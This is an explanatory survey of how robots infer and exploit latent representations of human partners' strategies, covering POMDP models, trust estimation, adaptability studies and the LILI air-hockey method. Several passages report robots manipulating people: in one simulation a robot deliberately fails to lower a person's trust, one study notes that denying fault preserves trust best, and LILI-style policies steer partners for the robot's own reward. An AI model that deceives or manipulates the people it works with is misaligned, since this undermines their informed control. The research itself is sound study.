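# Learned latent representations of human partner strategies for robot adaptation

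## What it means for a robot to represent a human partner's strategy

Robots that work with people do better when they can anticipate what a person will do. Engineers have built systems for driving, games, assembly, care and rehabilitation that compress recent interactions with a person into a small variable, which stands for the person's current way of acting. The systems choose the robot's actions partly using this variable, called a partner latent. "Latent" means that no sensor measures it and software has to infer it. A robot can use a partner latent to adapt to the person or to steer what the person does next. It is less clear whether the variable tracks something the person wants or only forecasts what the person will do.

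In *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, Parekh and Losey (2022) give an example in which a robot arm and a person each build a tower, adding one block per round. The robot earns reward when its tower matches the person's. It would have little to learn if the person always built the same tower, but people may respond differently to the robot's choices. If the arm nearly always takes green blocks, a competitive person who notices this switches to orange, while a cooperative person takes green to help. Someone else ignores the arm and builds the tower they like. One person may also switch between these strategies over days of work, a possibility Parekh and Losey allowed for when they later ran the task with volunteers.

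An ordinary learning algorithm treats the partner as a fixed part of the surroundings and repeats the actions that have led to high rewards. If green worked well in the early rounds, the algorithm settles on green. The competitive person then reacts to that choice, which makes the robot's earlier experience out of date. The Stanford AI Lab has published two simple cases of this failure. In air hockey, a standard learner that assumed a fixed opponent ended up blocking only on its left side. In a pursuit game, the target moved around a circle according to where the learner had finished the previous round, and the same algorithm drove to the centre every time. The target is never there, but the centre is the safest place to stop for a learner that cannot tell where the target will be.

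Research on people and machines that adapt to each other is mostly recent. In *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024) tabulated 77 reports, over half of them from the preceding four years. They noted that researchers use "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" loosely, sometimes as synonyms.

### Decision models with a hidden part

Nearly all of this work starts from the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP as a set of states of the world, a set of actions, a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $R(s,a)$. The designer chooses the rewards, which are numbers, to specify what the robot should achieve. A policy assigns an action to each state.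 The usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, the sum of future rewards $r_t$ weighted by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 so that later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. In the tower task, this assumption fails if the state contains only the blocks on the table, because the person's next move also depends on something internal to the person that the state omits.

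A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, makes room for that. The robot no longer sees the state. It receives an observation $o$, with probability $O(o \mid s', a)$, and keeps a belief $b$, which is a probability for every possible state. After each action and observation, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s', a)\,\sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}$$

The sum predicts the next state from the old belief and the action, the factor in front of it weights each state by how well it explains the observation, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a robot considers two kinds of partner equally likely: copiers, who repeat the robot's last colour nine times in ten, and contrarians, who repeat it two times in ten. One repeated colour raises the probability of a copier from 0.5 to 0.82, and a second raises it to 0.95. Kaelbling and colleagues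 point out that a correctly computed belief contains all the information from the past that is relevant to the present state. They also stress that a POMDP does not distinguish between acting to change the world and acting to learn about it. For example, a robot might take an orange block partly to see whether the person also chooses orange.

POMDPs take a lot of computation to solve because the belief space has as many dimensions as there are states. A mixed-observability MDP, or MOMDP, splits the state into a part $x$ that the robot observes and a part $y$ that it does not, and the robot keeps a belief over $y$ alone. In *Planning under Uncertainty for Robotic Tasks with Mixed Observability*, Ong, Png and colleagues give the example of an underwater vehicle with 100 possible horizontal positions, 5 depths and 25 orientations. If all three are uncertain, the belief space has 12,500 dimensions.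 If a pressure gauge and a gyroscope measure depth and orientation exactly, it reduces to 125 separate spaces of 100 dimensions each. MOMDPs suit collaborative tasks because the robot can usually see the workpiece and its own arm, and only the person's internal state is hidden.

The model closest to the tower task came from work on physical objects. In *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013) considered an agent that swings one bat after another. The bats differ in weight and length, and a few unseen numbers account for all the differences in how they move. A hidden-parameter MDP, or HiP-MDP, is a family of MDPs indexed by such numbers. Once the parameter is known, the problem is an ordinary MDP. For convenience, their version assumes that the reward is the same for every bat, that the parameter stays constant during a swing, and that the agent knows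 when it has picked up a new bat.

Parekh and Losey put a person in the place of the bat. Their hidden parameter is the latent strategy $z$, and it enters both the transitions, $T(s' \mid s, a, z)$, and the rewards, $R(s, z)$: a green block earns reward against one strategy and nothing against another. It stays constant within a round but changes between rounds by a rule that they call latent dynamics,

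$$z^{i+1} = f(z^i, \tau^i)$$

where $\tau^i$ is the robot's record of round $i$. No signal announces that a person has begun to follow a different rule. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) goes a step further, with a definition in which $z$ may change during an episode. A bat also does not respond to how the batter swung the last one. Because $\tau^i$ contains the robot's own actions, the robot can affect which strategy it meets next, and this opens the way to influence, meaning robot behaviour that changes how the human acts and thereby raises the robot's own reward. The literature uses the term ego agent for the robot or program whose policy is being learned, to keep it apart from its partner.

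### How software infers the variable

With a short list of candidate partners, Bayes' rule is enough, as with the copier and the contrarian. Without a list, designers mostly use a pair of neural networks. An encoder takes the record of a round and returns a few real numbers, $z = E(\tau)$. This vector is an embedding. Nobody can supply the correct vector for training, because nobody has observed the person's strategy, so a second network, the decoder, provides an indirect check. In Parekh and Losey's system it takes the embedding together with $\xi$, the robot's own states and actions, and tries to reconstruct the rewards $r$ that the robot received. Training adjusts both networks to shrink the error

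$$\lVert\, r - D(\xi, E(\tau)) \,\rVert$$

If the robot took a green block and earned full reward, the embedding must contain enough information for the decoder to recover that green was right. The Stanford AI Lab describes a variant that encodes one round and decodes the next, so the embedding serves as a prediction of the next round.

Two people who produce the same rewards in response to the same robot actions can share one embedding, even if their reasons differ, because the error term does not include colours, intentions or preferences. The embedding's axes are also unlabelled, whereas each entry in a belief over listed types corresponds to a partner model that somebody can inspect.

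### Four readings of z

$z$ can represent quite different things. In the narrowest case, it is the person's next action, such as placing an orange block. More often it is a strategy, a plan that shapes many small movements, such as building with purple blocks above orange ones. Knowing the strategy lets the robot predict a reach, a grasp and a placement together, but only while the plan lasts.

The representation of a partner's strategy may also identify a reward function. In *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues (2014) grouped demonstrations by human teams into a few human types. They then learned a reward function for each type by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would explain observed behaviour. The type is the hidden variable in a mixed-observability Markov decision process (MOMDP). They define it as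 a preference over what the robot should do, whereas most earlier models were designed to infer what people intended to do themselves.

$z$ may instead describe the person's state, such as fatigue, trust or willingness to give way. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017), the hidden variables are the person's current mode of doing the task and their adaptability, which sets the probability that they switch to the robot's mode. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) studies repeated lane changes. It separates the person's fast-changing strategy from their slow-changing belief about the robot, and its planner weighs influence against trust.

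These readings go out of date in different ways. A forecast of the next block is out of date within seconds. Fatigue builds up over a shift even if the robot does nothing new. A correct reward function should still hold when the robot changes its behaviour. The robot can seldom tell these readings apart from a single round, because a person may reach for the nearest block out of preference, out of habit or because of a sore shoulder, and the robot's record looks the same in each case.

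### Predictive states and preference estimates

There is an established theory of summaries that serve only to forecast. Littman, Sutton and Singh, in *Predictive Representations of State*, define a test as a sequence of actions and observations. Its prediction is the probability of seeing those observations if one takes those actions. A vector $p(h)$ of such predictions, made after history $h$, is a predictive state if it suffices to compute the prediction for every other test $t$:

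$$P(t \mid h) = f_t(p(h))$$

In their example, a system occupies one of five positions in a row. One action moves it left or right at random, and the other returns it to the right-hand end. A POMDP tracks the system with a belief over these hidden positions, but two well-chosen predictions are enough to track it. In *Predictive State Representations*, Singh, James and Rudary (2012) proved that predictive states of finite size can model some systems that no finite POMDP can. Accurate prediction therefore does not require any account of hidden causes. By the same reasoning, a robot could predict its partner very well from a vector in which nothing represents what the partner wants.

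The evidence for a predictive state is its accuracy on interactions not used in training. The range of robot actions in those interactions matters because, under the strict definition, the state must predict what follows every sequence of actions, including ones the robot has never tried. A learned partner latent is usually tested only on the actions its own robot tends to take. If that robot always picks green, accurate predictions of the person's behavior are weak evidence about what the person would do with a robot that picks orange.

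A preference estimate describes what the person wants, and it should stay valid when the robot behaves differently. To support one, an experimenter has to rule out other explanations for the person's choices. For example, a person who keeps choosing orange beside a green-picking robot may like orange, may want to differ from the robot, or may find the orange bin closer. All three explanations predict orange equally well, so more data of the same kind will not distinguish them. It would help to have the robot switch to orange, move the bins, or let the person build alone. The experimenter can also ask the person and compare the stated preference with the estimate. Agreement is some evidence for the estimate, although people sometimes misreport their own reasons. Even a good preference estimate can predict choices badly, since a tired person who wants orange may settle for green. Whether latents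 trained on the robot's rewards can pass tests like these is a separate question, and a low reconstruction error is not enough to show that they can.

### Opponent models and theory-of-mind networks

Partner modelling began with modelling opponents. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, trace it to early game theory and to "fictitious play", a 1951 procedure in which each player assumes that the other will choose moves as often as they have in the past. Rational learning, in which players hold Bayesian beliefs over a space of possible strategies, followed in the 1990s. Most chess programs did without such models and planned against a perfect adversary, but some researchers saw that a program could get better results by exploiting real players' weaknesses. By Albrecht and Stone's general definition, a model takes in the history of interaction and returns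 a prediction of some property of the other agent, such as its next action, its class ("aggressive", for example) or its goal. The early methods assumed that the other agent's behaviour was fixed, because tracking changes made the problem much harder.

Theory-of-mind networks replaced hand-built opponent models with learned embeddings. They are named after the human ability to represent what others believe, want and intend, which psychologists call theory of mind. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a network called ToMnet to predict what artificial agents would do next in small grid mazes, based on their observed behavior. Its character net turns each of an agent's past episodes into a vector and adds the vectors up, $e_{\text{char}} = \sum_j f_\theta(\tau_j)$. A second part embeds what the agent has done so far in the current episode, and a third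 uses both embeddings to predict the agent's next action, the object it will eventually take and the squares it will visit. Through training on many agents, the shared weights come to encode how agents generally behave, so a few episodes of a new agent are enough to refine the predictions.

In one experiment each agent had its own fixed rewards for four coloured objects. The ToMnet did not have to infer those rewards, yet when Rabinowitz and colleagues restricted the character embedding to two dimensions, agents with the same favourite object clustered together. This happened even when the network was trained only to predict the next action, so training on prediction alone can produce a representation from which preferences are easy to read. The set-up favoured that result, because the agents planned optimally and the walls and objects moved from maze to maze, which left an agent's rewards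 as the main thing that stayed the same across its episodes. With more complex agents and eight dimensions, the researchers could find no clear structure until they added a penalty on how much information the embedding carried. Some of those agents were blind to the maze and could not act on the preferences in their reward functions. Their behaviour therefore gave no evidence of their favourite object, and the part of the embedding that otherwise recorded it fell back to its default value.

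The ToMnet also only observed the agents, with a full view of the maze, and they never reacted to it. *ToMCAT* (2025) applies the same design to teams, using one network to make predictions about several kinds of teammate from the viewpoint of an agent acting alongside them.

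## Robots that keep beliefs over a few human types

If most people do a task in one of a few ways, a robot can keep a short list of partner models with a probability for each. An expert can write the list by hand, but has to start again for every new task. In *Efficient Model Learning from Joint-Action Demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, Nikolaidis, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2015) instead derived the list from demonstrations. They assumed that a few "dominant" strategies account for most of what people do, and tested the resulting robot with volunteers.

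### From demonstrations to types

Each demonstration is a sequence of alternating human and robot actions. The demonstrators chose the robot's actions as well as their own, so a sequence shows what that person wanted the robot to do. The software first sorts the sequences into clusters, which become the human types. It describes each cluster $z$ by a table of transition probabilities $\theta_z(a \mid a')$, the chance that action $a$ follows action $a'$. Starting from random tables, it assigns each sequence $x_i$, of length $l$, to the cluster that makes the sequence most probable:

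$$z_i = \arg\max_z \prod_{j=2}^{l} \theta_z(x_i^j \mid x_i^{j-1})$$

The algorithm then recalculates each table by counting the transitions in the sequences assigned to it, and repeats the assignment and recalculation until no sequence changes cluster. The researchers chose the number of clusters at which adding one more would barely reduce the spread within clusters. In their 2014 version, Nikolaidis and colleagues had tried every number from two to ten and compared the results using a score that penalises extra parameters.

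So far the types only group people who behave alike. The next step gives each type a reward function by inverse reinforcement learning. A vector of features $\phi(s)$ describes each state of the task, and the software averages the discounted feature totals over the $n_z$ demonstrations of type $z$:

$$\hat\mu_z = \frac{1}{n_z}\sum_{i=1}^{n_z}\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,\phi(s_t^{(i)})$$

The method searches for reward functions whose best policies, when mixed, produce nearly the same totals as the demonstrations. It then keeps the reward function whose policy has the largest share of the mixture. Other reward functions could produce the same totals, so the chosen function is one of several possible explanations of the demonstrations.

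Finally, the robot plans in a mixed-observability Markov decision process (MOMDP), where the reward for each action depends on the person's hidden type and the current step of the task, which the robot can observe. If the robot is unsure of the type, it can wait for the person to start before committing to an action.

Suppose that two types are equally likely at the start. At this point in the task, people of type A move their hand to the left with probability 0.8 and people of type B with probability 0.3. One movement to the left raises the probability of type A to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or about 0.73. After two such movements it is

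$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8^2}{0.5 \times 0.8^2 + 0.5 \times 0.3^2} = \frac{0.64}{0.73} \approx 0.88$$

A movement to the right would then lower it to 0.67. This calculation counts each movement as separate evidence, so 0.88 is too high if the person went left twice only because the brush was lying there. In the experiment, the researchers set the two probabilities by hand. The beliefs always add up to one over the listed types, even when the person fits none of them.

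### The box-refinishing experiment

An industrial robot held a box while a person refinished a surface of the box with a brush. The robot had to bring the box to a position that suited the person, whose hand it tracked with a glove and eight motion-capture cameras. Fifteen people provided demonstrations, and clustering found four types, which differed in whether the box went to the left or right and whether the robot tilted and lowered it. Another 36 people took part in the experiment, each working from four standing positions under three conditions. In one, they told the robot what to do by voice. In another, the robot followed a policy based on rewards that an expert had written and revised by hand. In the third, it used the learned types and rewards.

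Nikolaidis and colleagues analysed answers from 30 participants, after dropping two with incomplete surveys and four at random to keep the groups equal. Participants agreed more strongly that the robot anticipated their actions when it used the learned types than when they commanded it by voice. They also found the robot with learned types more responsive than the one with hand-written rewards. The researchers attribute this to the expert having grouped people by where the box ended up, whereas the algorithm used the whole sequence of actions.

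Teams took 102.8 seconds on average with the learned types, 107.4 with voice commands and 111.4 with hand-written rewards, but these differences were not statistically significant. Times varied far more with voice commands, with a standard deviation of 33 seconds compared with about 8 for the learned types. From the far-left position, people finished faster with voice commands because a few simple ones were enough. At two other positions, teams were significantly faster with the learned types.

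Each type's reward is meant to represent a preference, and the demonstrations partly support this because people chose the robot's actions themselves. However, the researchers told participants where to stand, and each position called for a different placement of the box, so a type may describe where someone is standing more than what that person likes. The evidence for personal preferences would be stronger if two people standing in the same spot consistently wanted the box in different places.

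Several participants also said they preferred to be in control. Those who had been quick at commanding the robot tended to prefer doing so (a correlation of −0.58 between time taken and preference). A reward function over box positions cannot represent a preference for control. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) credits user clustering with making assembly more efficient, but cites findings that fully autonomous assistance can make people feel they have less agency.

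### Willingness to switch to the robot's plan

The box robot tries to do what its partner's type wants. This is a poor policy if the person's plan is worse than one the robot knows. Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, considered a person and a robot, HERB, carrying a table through a door. HERB's forward-facing sensor has a clear view of the door if HERB faces it (Goal A), but a person who does not know about the sensor may prefer the opposite arrangement (Goal B). If HERB insists on Goal A, the person might lose trust in it, so HERB would do better to insist only with people who are willing to change.

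Their bounded-memory adaptation model describes that willingness with one number, the adaptability $\alpha$. The model assumes a few "modes", each a complete way of doing the task. At each step the person switches to the robot's mode with probability $\alpha$ and keeps their own with probability $1-\alpha$. The model also allows a small probability of random actions. "Bounded memory" means the person considers only the last $k$ steps and takes the robot's mode to be the one it followed most often in them.

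The person's adaptability, $\alpha$, is the hidden part of a mixed-observability Markov decision process (MOMDP) and can be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Suppose all five values are equally likely and the person then insists on their own plan once. Ignoring random actions, a person with adaptability $\alpha$ does this with probability $1-\alpha$, so the probabilities of the five values become 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and the expected adaptability falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The robot, HERB, starts by turning the table towards Goal A and gives way if this estimate becomes low enough.

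In a pilot with 30 people, the robot had a memory length of $k = 1$, and in 23% of cases the person and the robot kept switching to each other's plans. When the person returned to their original plan, the robot counted this as adaptation because it had just been following that plan itself. With $k = 3$, it could recognise that the person was insisting on their original plan.

The main study had 69 participants, who worked with HERB online by choosing rotations and watching videos of the result. The table started slightly turned towards Goal B so that it looked closer, and the researchers kept only people who said they preferred Goal B. One group worked with a robot that always insisted on Goal A, and another worked with the adaptive robot. A third group used cross-training, in which the person and the robot swap roles so that the robot can learn the person's preference.

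With the adaptive robot, 57% of people changed to Goal A, compared with 26% after cross-training. Everyone changed with the insistent robot, since they could not finish otherwise. People rated the adaptive robot as more trustworthy than the insistent one, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.048). Satisfaction did not differ significantly between these two groups. One in five people who worked with the insistent robot criticised its behaviour in their comments. Ratings of the adaptive robot's trustworthiness, actions and collaboration were no worse than those after cross-training, within a margin of half a point on a five-point scale.

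The robot used $\alpha$ to estimate each participant's adaptability, meaning how readily they would give up the preference they had already stated. Switching to Goal A does not show that a participant had come to prefer it, because the table did not move until both partners turned it the same way.

Two follow-up studies suggest that adaptability is not a fixed trait. In the first, 43 people carried the table again after HERB's belief was reset. Those who had kept to their own plan the first time had seen it work, and afterwards they were more confident in their own ability and trusted HERB more. The researchers had expected the increased trust to make them more willing to change, but only 13% of them changed their plan.

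In the second, 58 people carried the table and then had to pass HERB in a hallway. Of those who had held out over the table, 79% held out again, while those who had adapted split evenly between adapting and holding out. Behaviour in the first task explained only about 12% of the variation in the second. Some people had learned to expect HERB to give way. One wrote, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground." For these people, the robot's earlier behaviour had helped to produce the unwillingness it was now trying to estimate. Others thought they were on the correct side because people should walk on the right.

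Later versions keep adaptability separate from the person's goal. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, when a person insists on a goal, the robot raises its estimate of that goal's probability and lowers its estimate of the person's adaptability. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) adds compliance, the probability that a person follows a spoken command, because people may respond to an instruction but not to a push on the table. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) uses the same equations for willingness to adapt, strategies and preferences, so one cannot tell from the equations alone which of these a robot has estimated.

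A robot's explanation can also change a person's willingness quickly. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) describes a robot that estimates how likely its partner is to help at the next turn. In one session, the estimate fell to 0.05 after two refusals. The robot then explained that it could not use scissors, the person accepted the next two requests, and the estimate rose to 0.8. The person may have disliked the work as much as before but helped because the robot could not do it.

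### Trust as the hidden variable

A person may also refuse to cooperate with a robot because they expect it to fail. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, an extended version of *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) made trust the hidden variable in a POMDP. Their robot clears three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time it reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or step in and move the object themselves. The team earns 1 point if the robot succeeds with a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. The team loses no points if the robot drops a bottle, but loses 4 if it drops the can and 9 if it breaks the glass. If the person steps in, the team earns nothing.

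Trust, $\theta$, runs from 1 to 7. It determines $b_j$, the person's belief that the robot will succeed with object $j$, and the belief determines the probability that the person lets it try:

$$b_j = \sigma(\gamma_j\theta + \eta_j), \qquad P(\text{let it try}) = \sigma\big(b_j\, r_j^{+} + (1-b_j)\, r_j^{-}\big)$$

Here $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability, $r_j^{+}$ and $r_j^{-}$ are the points for success and failure, and the software learns $\gamma_j$ and $\eta_j$ from data. Someone who thinks the robot has an even chance of success lets it take a bottle with probability 0.62 but the glass with probability 0.05. If their belief in success rises to 0.9, the probability for the glass rises to 0.86. So it makes sense for the robot to start with the bottles.

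To learn how trust changes, Chen and colleagues showed videos of the task to online participants and asked them to rate their trust after every step. They kept data from 222 people. Trust rose when the robot succeeded and fell when it failed, and it fell further when it had been higher. A model that included trust had more parameters than one without it and predicted people's choices only slightly better, with a log-likelihood of −153.4 against −156.4.

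The researchers then compared the trust-based robot with one that ignored trust and took the glass first. Neither robot failed in these tests, and neither had access to the participants' trust ratings. Among 201 online participants, those working with the trust-based robot stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. In a test with a real robot and 20 people, nobody stepped in for the can, and the rate for the glass was 71% lower. Teams with the trust-based robot scored significantly more points in both tests, but the change in average trust did not differ significantly between the two robots. Because the study had no robot that always took the bottles first without estimating trust, it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the estimate and how much from the order of the objects.

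The same planning method can lower a person's trust when the robot often fails. In simulation, Chen and colleagues gave the robot a 90% chance of dropping the glass and allowed it to fail on purpose. It reached for the can first to find out how much the person trusted it. If the person did not step in, it deliberately failed with the bottles to make the person more likely to take over the glass. This policy lost 1.36 points on average, while a policy that maximised trust lost 1.65. The researchers did not test deliberate failure with people.

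Trust in this model is what a person expects of the robot, not what they want. Every participant received the same table of points, and the model treats those points as what everyone wants. Someone who wants to keep the glass intact steps in when their trust is low and lets the robot continue when their trust is high.

Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, reduced trust to two values, high and low. Their participants imagined working in a hospital and decided in each of 60 trials whether a robot should deliver medicine by itself or under their remote control. The robot succeeded in 75% of its own deliveries. After a failure it gave an explanation, apologised and promised to do better, or denied that it had made a mistake. From the choices of 16 people, the researchers estimated how trust changed from one trial to the next:

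| What happened | Probability that high trust stays high | Probability that low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Failure, short explanation | 0.83 | 0 |
| Failure, long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Failure, apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Failure, denial | 0.88 | 0 |

Denial preserved trust best, so a robot that planned only to keep trust high would favor it. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denial when the robot is at fault. They have not yet built a robot that plans with these estimates, and 16 participants is a small sample for comparing five outcomes. They report that the estimates correspond to participants' own ratings of trust, evidence that the variable measures more than a habit of choosing one option. But it also seems partly to record the person's last choice, since high trust became low with probability 0.86 after a trial in which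 the person steered the robot, even though the robot had made no delivery of its own in that trial.

### Discrete types since 2025

Recent systems still use short lists, though the entries vary. The software agents in *RecBayes* (2025) keep probabilities over a library of known teams and tasks. They eventually identified every combination correctly, and tasks were easier to identify than teams. Knowing which team it has joined helps an agent predict its teammates' moves, but a team's identity doesn't necessarily show what its members want.

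Attitude to risk is closer to a preference, since it affects how a person values a gamble. A study in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) paired risk-averse and risk-seeking people with robots that assumed one of the two attitudes. A wrong assumption significantly lowered the team's reward and the number of tasks it completed, both in simulation and with people. Distinguishing between even two types can therefore matter, although the experimenters set each robot's assumption rather than having the robot infer the person's type.

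Language models can now work with types that people have described in words. In *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025), a model sees a user's earlier behaviour and a list of all possible preferences, and picks the one that applies to the current task. The labels are easy to inspect, but the model can only choose from the list. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) combines a language-model planner with a belief over a few possible views of the goal. In a pilot, the experimenters gave each participant one of three views, and the robot also considered a fourth that nobody had. Average trust rose from 68.6 before the experiment to 84.9 with the full system and 81.1 with a simpler language-model planner. It fell to 57.1 with a policy trained by reinforcement learning, which frustrated four people so much that they stopped early. Most of the improvement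 therefore came with the language model, and the belief over goals added little to trust. The robot was inferring a goal that the experimenters had assigned, so a correct guess isn't evidence of the participant's personal taste.

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents the closest successor to the 2015 method. The system also clusters users and learns a reward function for each cluster, but it learns from users' labels of recorded robot movements as good or bad. It first trains a shared encoder on the movements without the labels. It then alternates between assigning each user to the reward function that best explains their labels and retraining each reward function on its assigned users. Users outside a cluster still have a small weight in its training, to keep small clusters from overfitting their members' labels.

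The researchers kept the list short because medical exoskeletons in the United States need software validation and clinical evaluation, and a company can check five policies more easily than one for every user. With 30 users and 50 labels from each, the system separated people with different preferences better than clustering methods that first analysed each user alone. For five clusters, it scored 0.54 on a standard measure of separation, compared with 0.27 for the best alternative. It also served users better than individual reward models did when labels were scarce.

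These judgements are better evidence of preference than a partner's actions in a shared task, because the user does not have to react to the robot while giving them. But the 30 users were computer programs with preset weights for qualities such as stable posture and low energy use, so Kim and colleagues could compare the clusters with the users' true preferences. They have yet to try the system with people, whose true preferences they would not know.

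## An air hockey robot that learns and steers its opponent's strategy

A robot that keeps a list of human types depends on demonstrations, labels or an expert to supply the list. LILI (Learning and Influencing Latent Intent), which Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, works without such a list. The robot used only the record of its own movements and rewards to learn to predict its partner's next strategy and how its own behaviour would change that strategy. The researchers tested the method in simulation and then on a real air hockey table, where one robot arm defended a goal against another.

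### Inferring a strategy the robot never sees

The method divides time into rounds. In air hockey, a round is one shot, and the partner's latent strategy $z$ might be the part of the goal it is aiming at. As in the tower task, $z$ stays fixed within a round and changes between rounds according to a rule, the latent dynamics $f$. LILI assumes that this rule never changes. According to *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, most methods that represent people with latent variables still make this assumption.

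The robot cannot observe $z$ or the rule. It records only $\tau^k$, the list of its own states, actions and rewards over the $H$ time steps of round $k$. An encoder with weights $\phi$ uses this record to predict $z$ for the next round, $z^{k+1} = E_\phi(\tau^k)$. The encoder therefore has to infer both the partner's strategy in round $k$ and what the partner will do next.

One round can contain enough evidence for this. Suppose a robot is looking for a hidden target on a flat surface, and its reward at each step is minus its distance to the target. Three of these distances, measured from points not on one line, determine where the target is. If the target then moves in a direction that depends on where the robot stopped, the same record is also enough to predict the target's next position. The prediction would fail for a partner who reacts to the last three rounds, because the encoder receives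 only the last one. *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions* (Wang, Shih and colleagues, 2021) uses the same kind of encoder and describes it as a simplification that often works well in practice.

A decoder with weights $\psi$ tests each prediction against what happened. At every step $t$ of round $k$, the decoder receives the robot's state $s_t^k$ and action $a_t^k$, along with the strategy that the encoder predicted from round $k-1$. It has to predict the robot's next state and its reward. Training adjusts both networks so that they assign the highest possible probability to the outcomes that the robot actually recorded:

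$$\max_{\phi,\psi}\ \sum_{k=2}^{i}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\log p_{\phi,\psi}\big(s_{t+1}^{k},\, r_t^{k}\ \big|\ s_t^{k},\, a_t^{k},\, \tau^{k-1}\big)$$

The sum starts at the second round because the first has no earlier round to predict it from. If the decoder's errors are assumed to follow a normal distribution with fixed variance, this objective amounts to minimising the squared error of the predicted states and rewards.

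LILI's decoder must predict the robot's next states as well as its rewards, whereas Parekh and Losey's later loss covers only the rewards. Predicting the next states can help when a partner's strategy changes how the robot moves but not the rewards it receives.

### Choosing actions with the prediction

To train the robot to respond to the strategy it predicts, Xie and colleagues used soft actor-critic, a general reinforcement learning algorithm described in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018). One network, the actor, is the robot's policy and selects actions. Another, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow from an action. The algorithm can learn from old data as well as new data. It also rewards the actor for randomness in its choices, so that the robot keeps trying alternatives.

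In LILI, the policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s, z^i)$, with actor weights $\theta$, depends on the robot's state $s$ and the predicted strategy $z^i$. In each training cycle, the robot plays a round using its current prediction, stores the record, and then draws pairs of consecutive rounds from memory. The encoder uses the first round in each pair to predict the strategy in the second, and the decoder, critic and actor learn from the second round using that prediction. The encoder then predicts the strategy for the next round.

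Storing rounds in pairs makes old data more useful. Suppose the robot's memory contains many rounds in which it moved left to defend the goal. This worked when the shot went left and failed when it went elsewhere. A learner without $z$ can only average these results, which is little help in predicting whether moving left will block the next shot. With $z$ attached to each round, the robot can tell these situations apart and learn from both the successes and the failures.

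Training also updates the encoder using the critic's errors, so $z$ can hold information that improves the estimate of long-run reward even if it does not help predict the next round.

### Why influence needs no bonus

Xie and colleagues trained the policy to maximise its reward over many rounds. Let $G_i$ be the total reward that the robot earns during round $i$, which depends on the partner's strategy $z^i$. The policy maximises the expected value of

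$$\gamma\, G_1 + \gamma^2 G_2 + \gamma^3 G_3 + \dots$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. No term pays the robot for changing its partner's strategy.

Influence follows from the latent dynamics. Let $V(z)$ be the most reward the robot can collect from now on if its partner is about to use strategy $z$, and let $R(\tau, z)$ be the reward for a whole round. Leaving out randomness,

$$V(z) = \max_{\tau}\Big[\,R(\tau, z) + \gamma\, V\big(f(z,\tau)\big)\Big]$$

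The first term is the robot's reward in this round. The second is the reward it can get later, which depends on $f(z,\tau)$, the strategy the partner will adopt in response to this round. A robot that maximises the sum will accept a slightly lower reward in this round if that leads the partner to a strategy that gives the robot more reward later.

For this to happen, the partner has to react to the robot. If $f$ ignores $\tau$, the second term is the same whatever the robot does. The partner's strategies must also differ in value to the robot, or it gains nothing by changing which one the partner uses.

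During training, the critic passes this information back from each round to the one before. Kim, Riemer and colleagues (2022) built their own version of LILI for comparison in *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained its critic towards the target $y = r + \gamma\, v(s', z')$, where $r$ is the reward just received and $v$ estimates the future reward from the next state $s'$ when the partner uses its next strategy $z'$. An action therefore gets a higher value if it leads to a $z'$ with higher estimated future reward.

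To separate prediction from influence, Xie and colleagues trained a variant called "LILI (no influence)". It has the same encoder and decoder but maximises the reward from one round at a time, which removes the second term. It can learn to predict its partner's changes in strategy but is not rewarded for causing them.

LILAC, an earlier method of the same kind, could not represent the robot's influence on its partner. Xie, Harrison and Finn (2020) introduced it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity* for robots that learn in changing conditions, such as varying terrain or weather. LILAC's hidden variable changes between rounds with probability $p(z^{i+1} \mid z^i)$, which does not depend on the robot's actions. This assumption is reasonable for rain, but it fails when a partner reacts to the robot.

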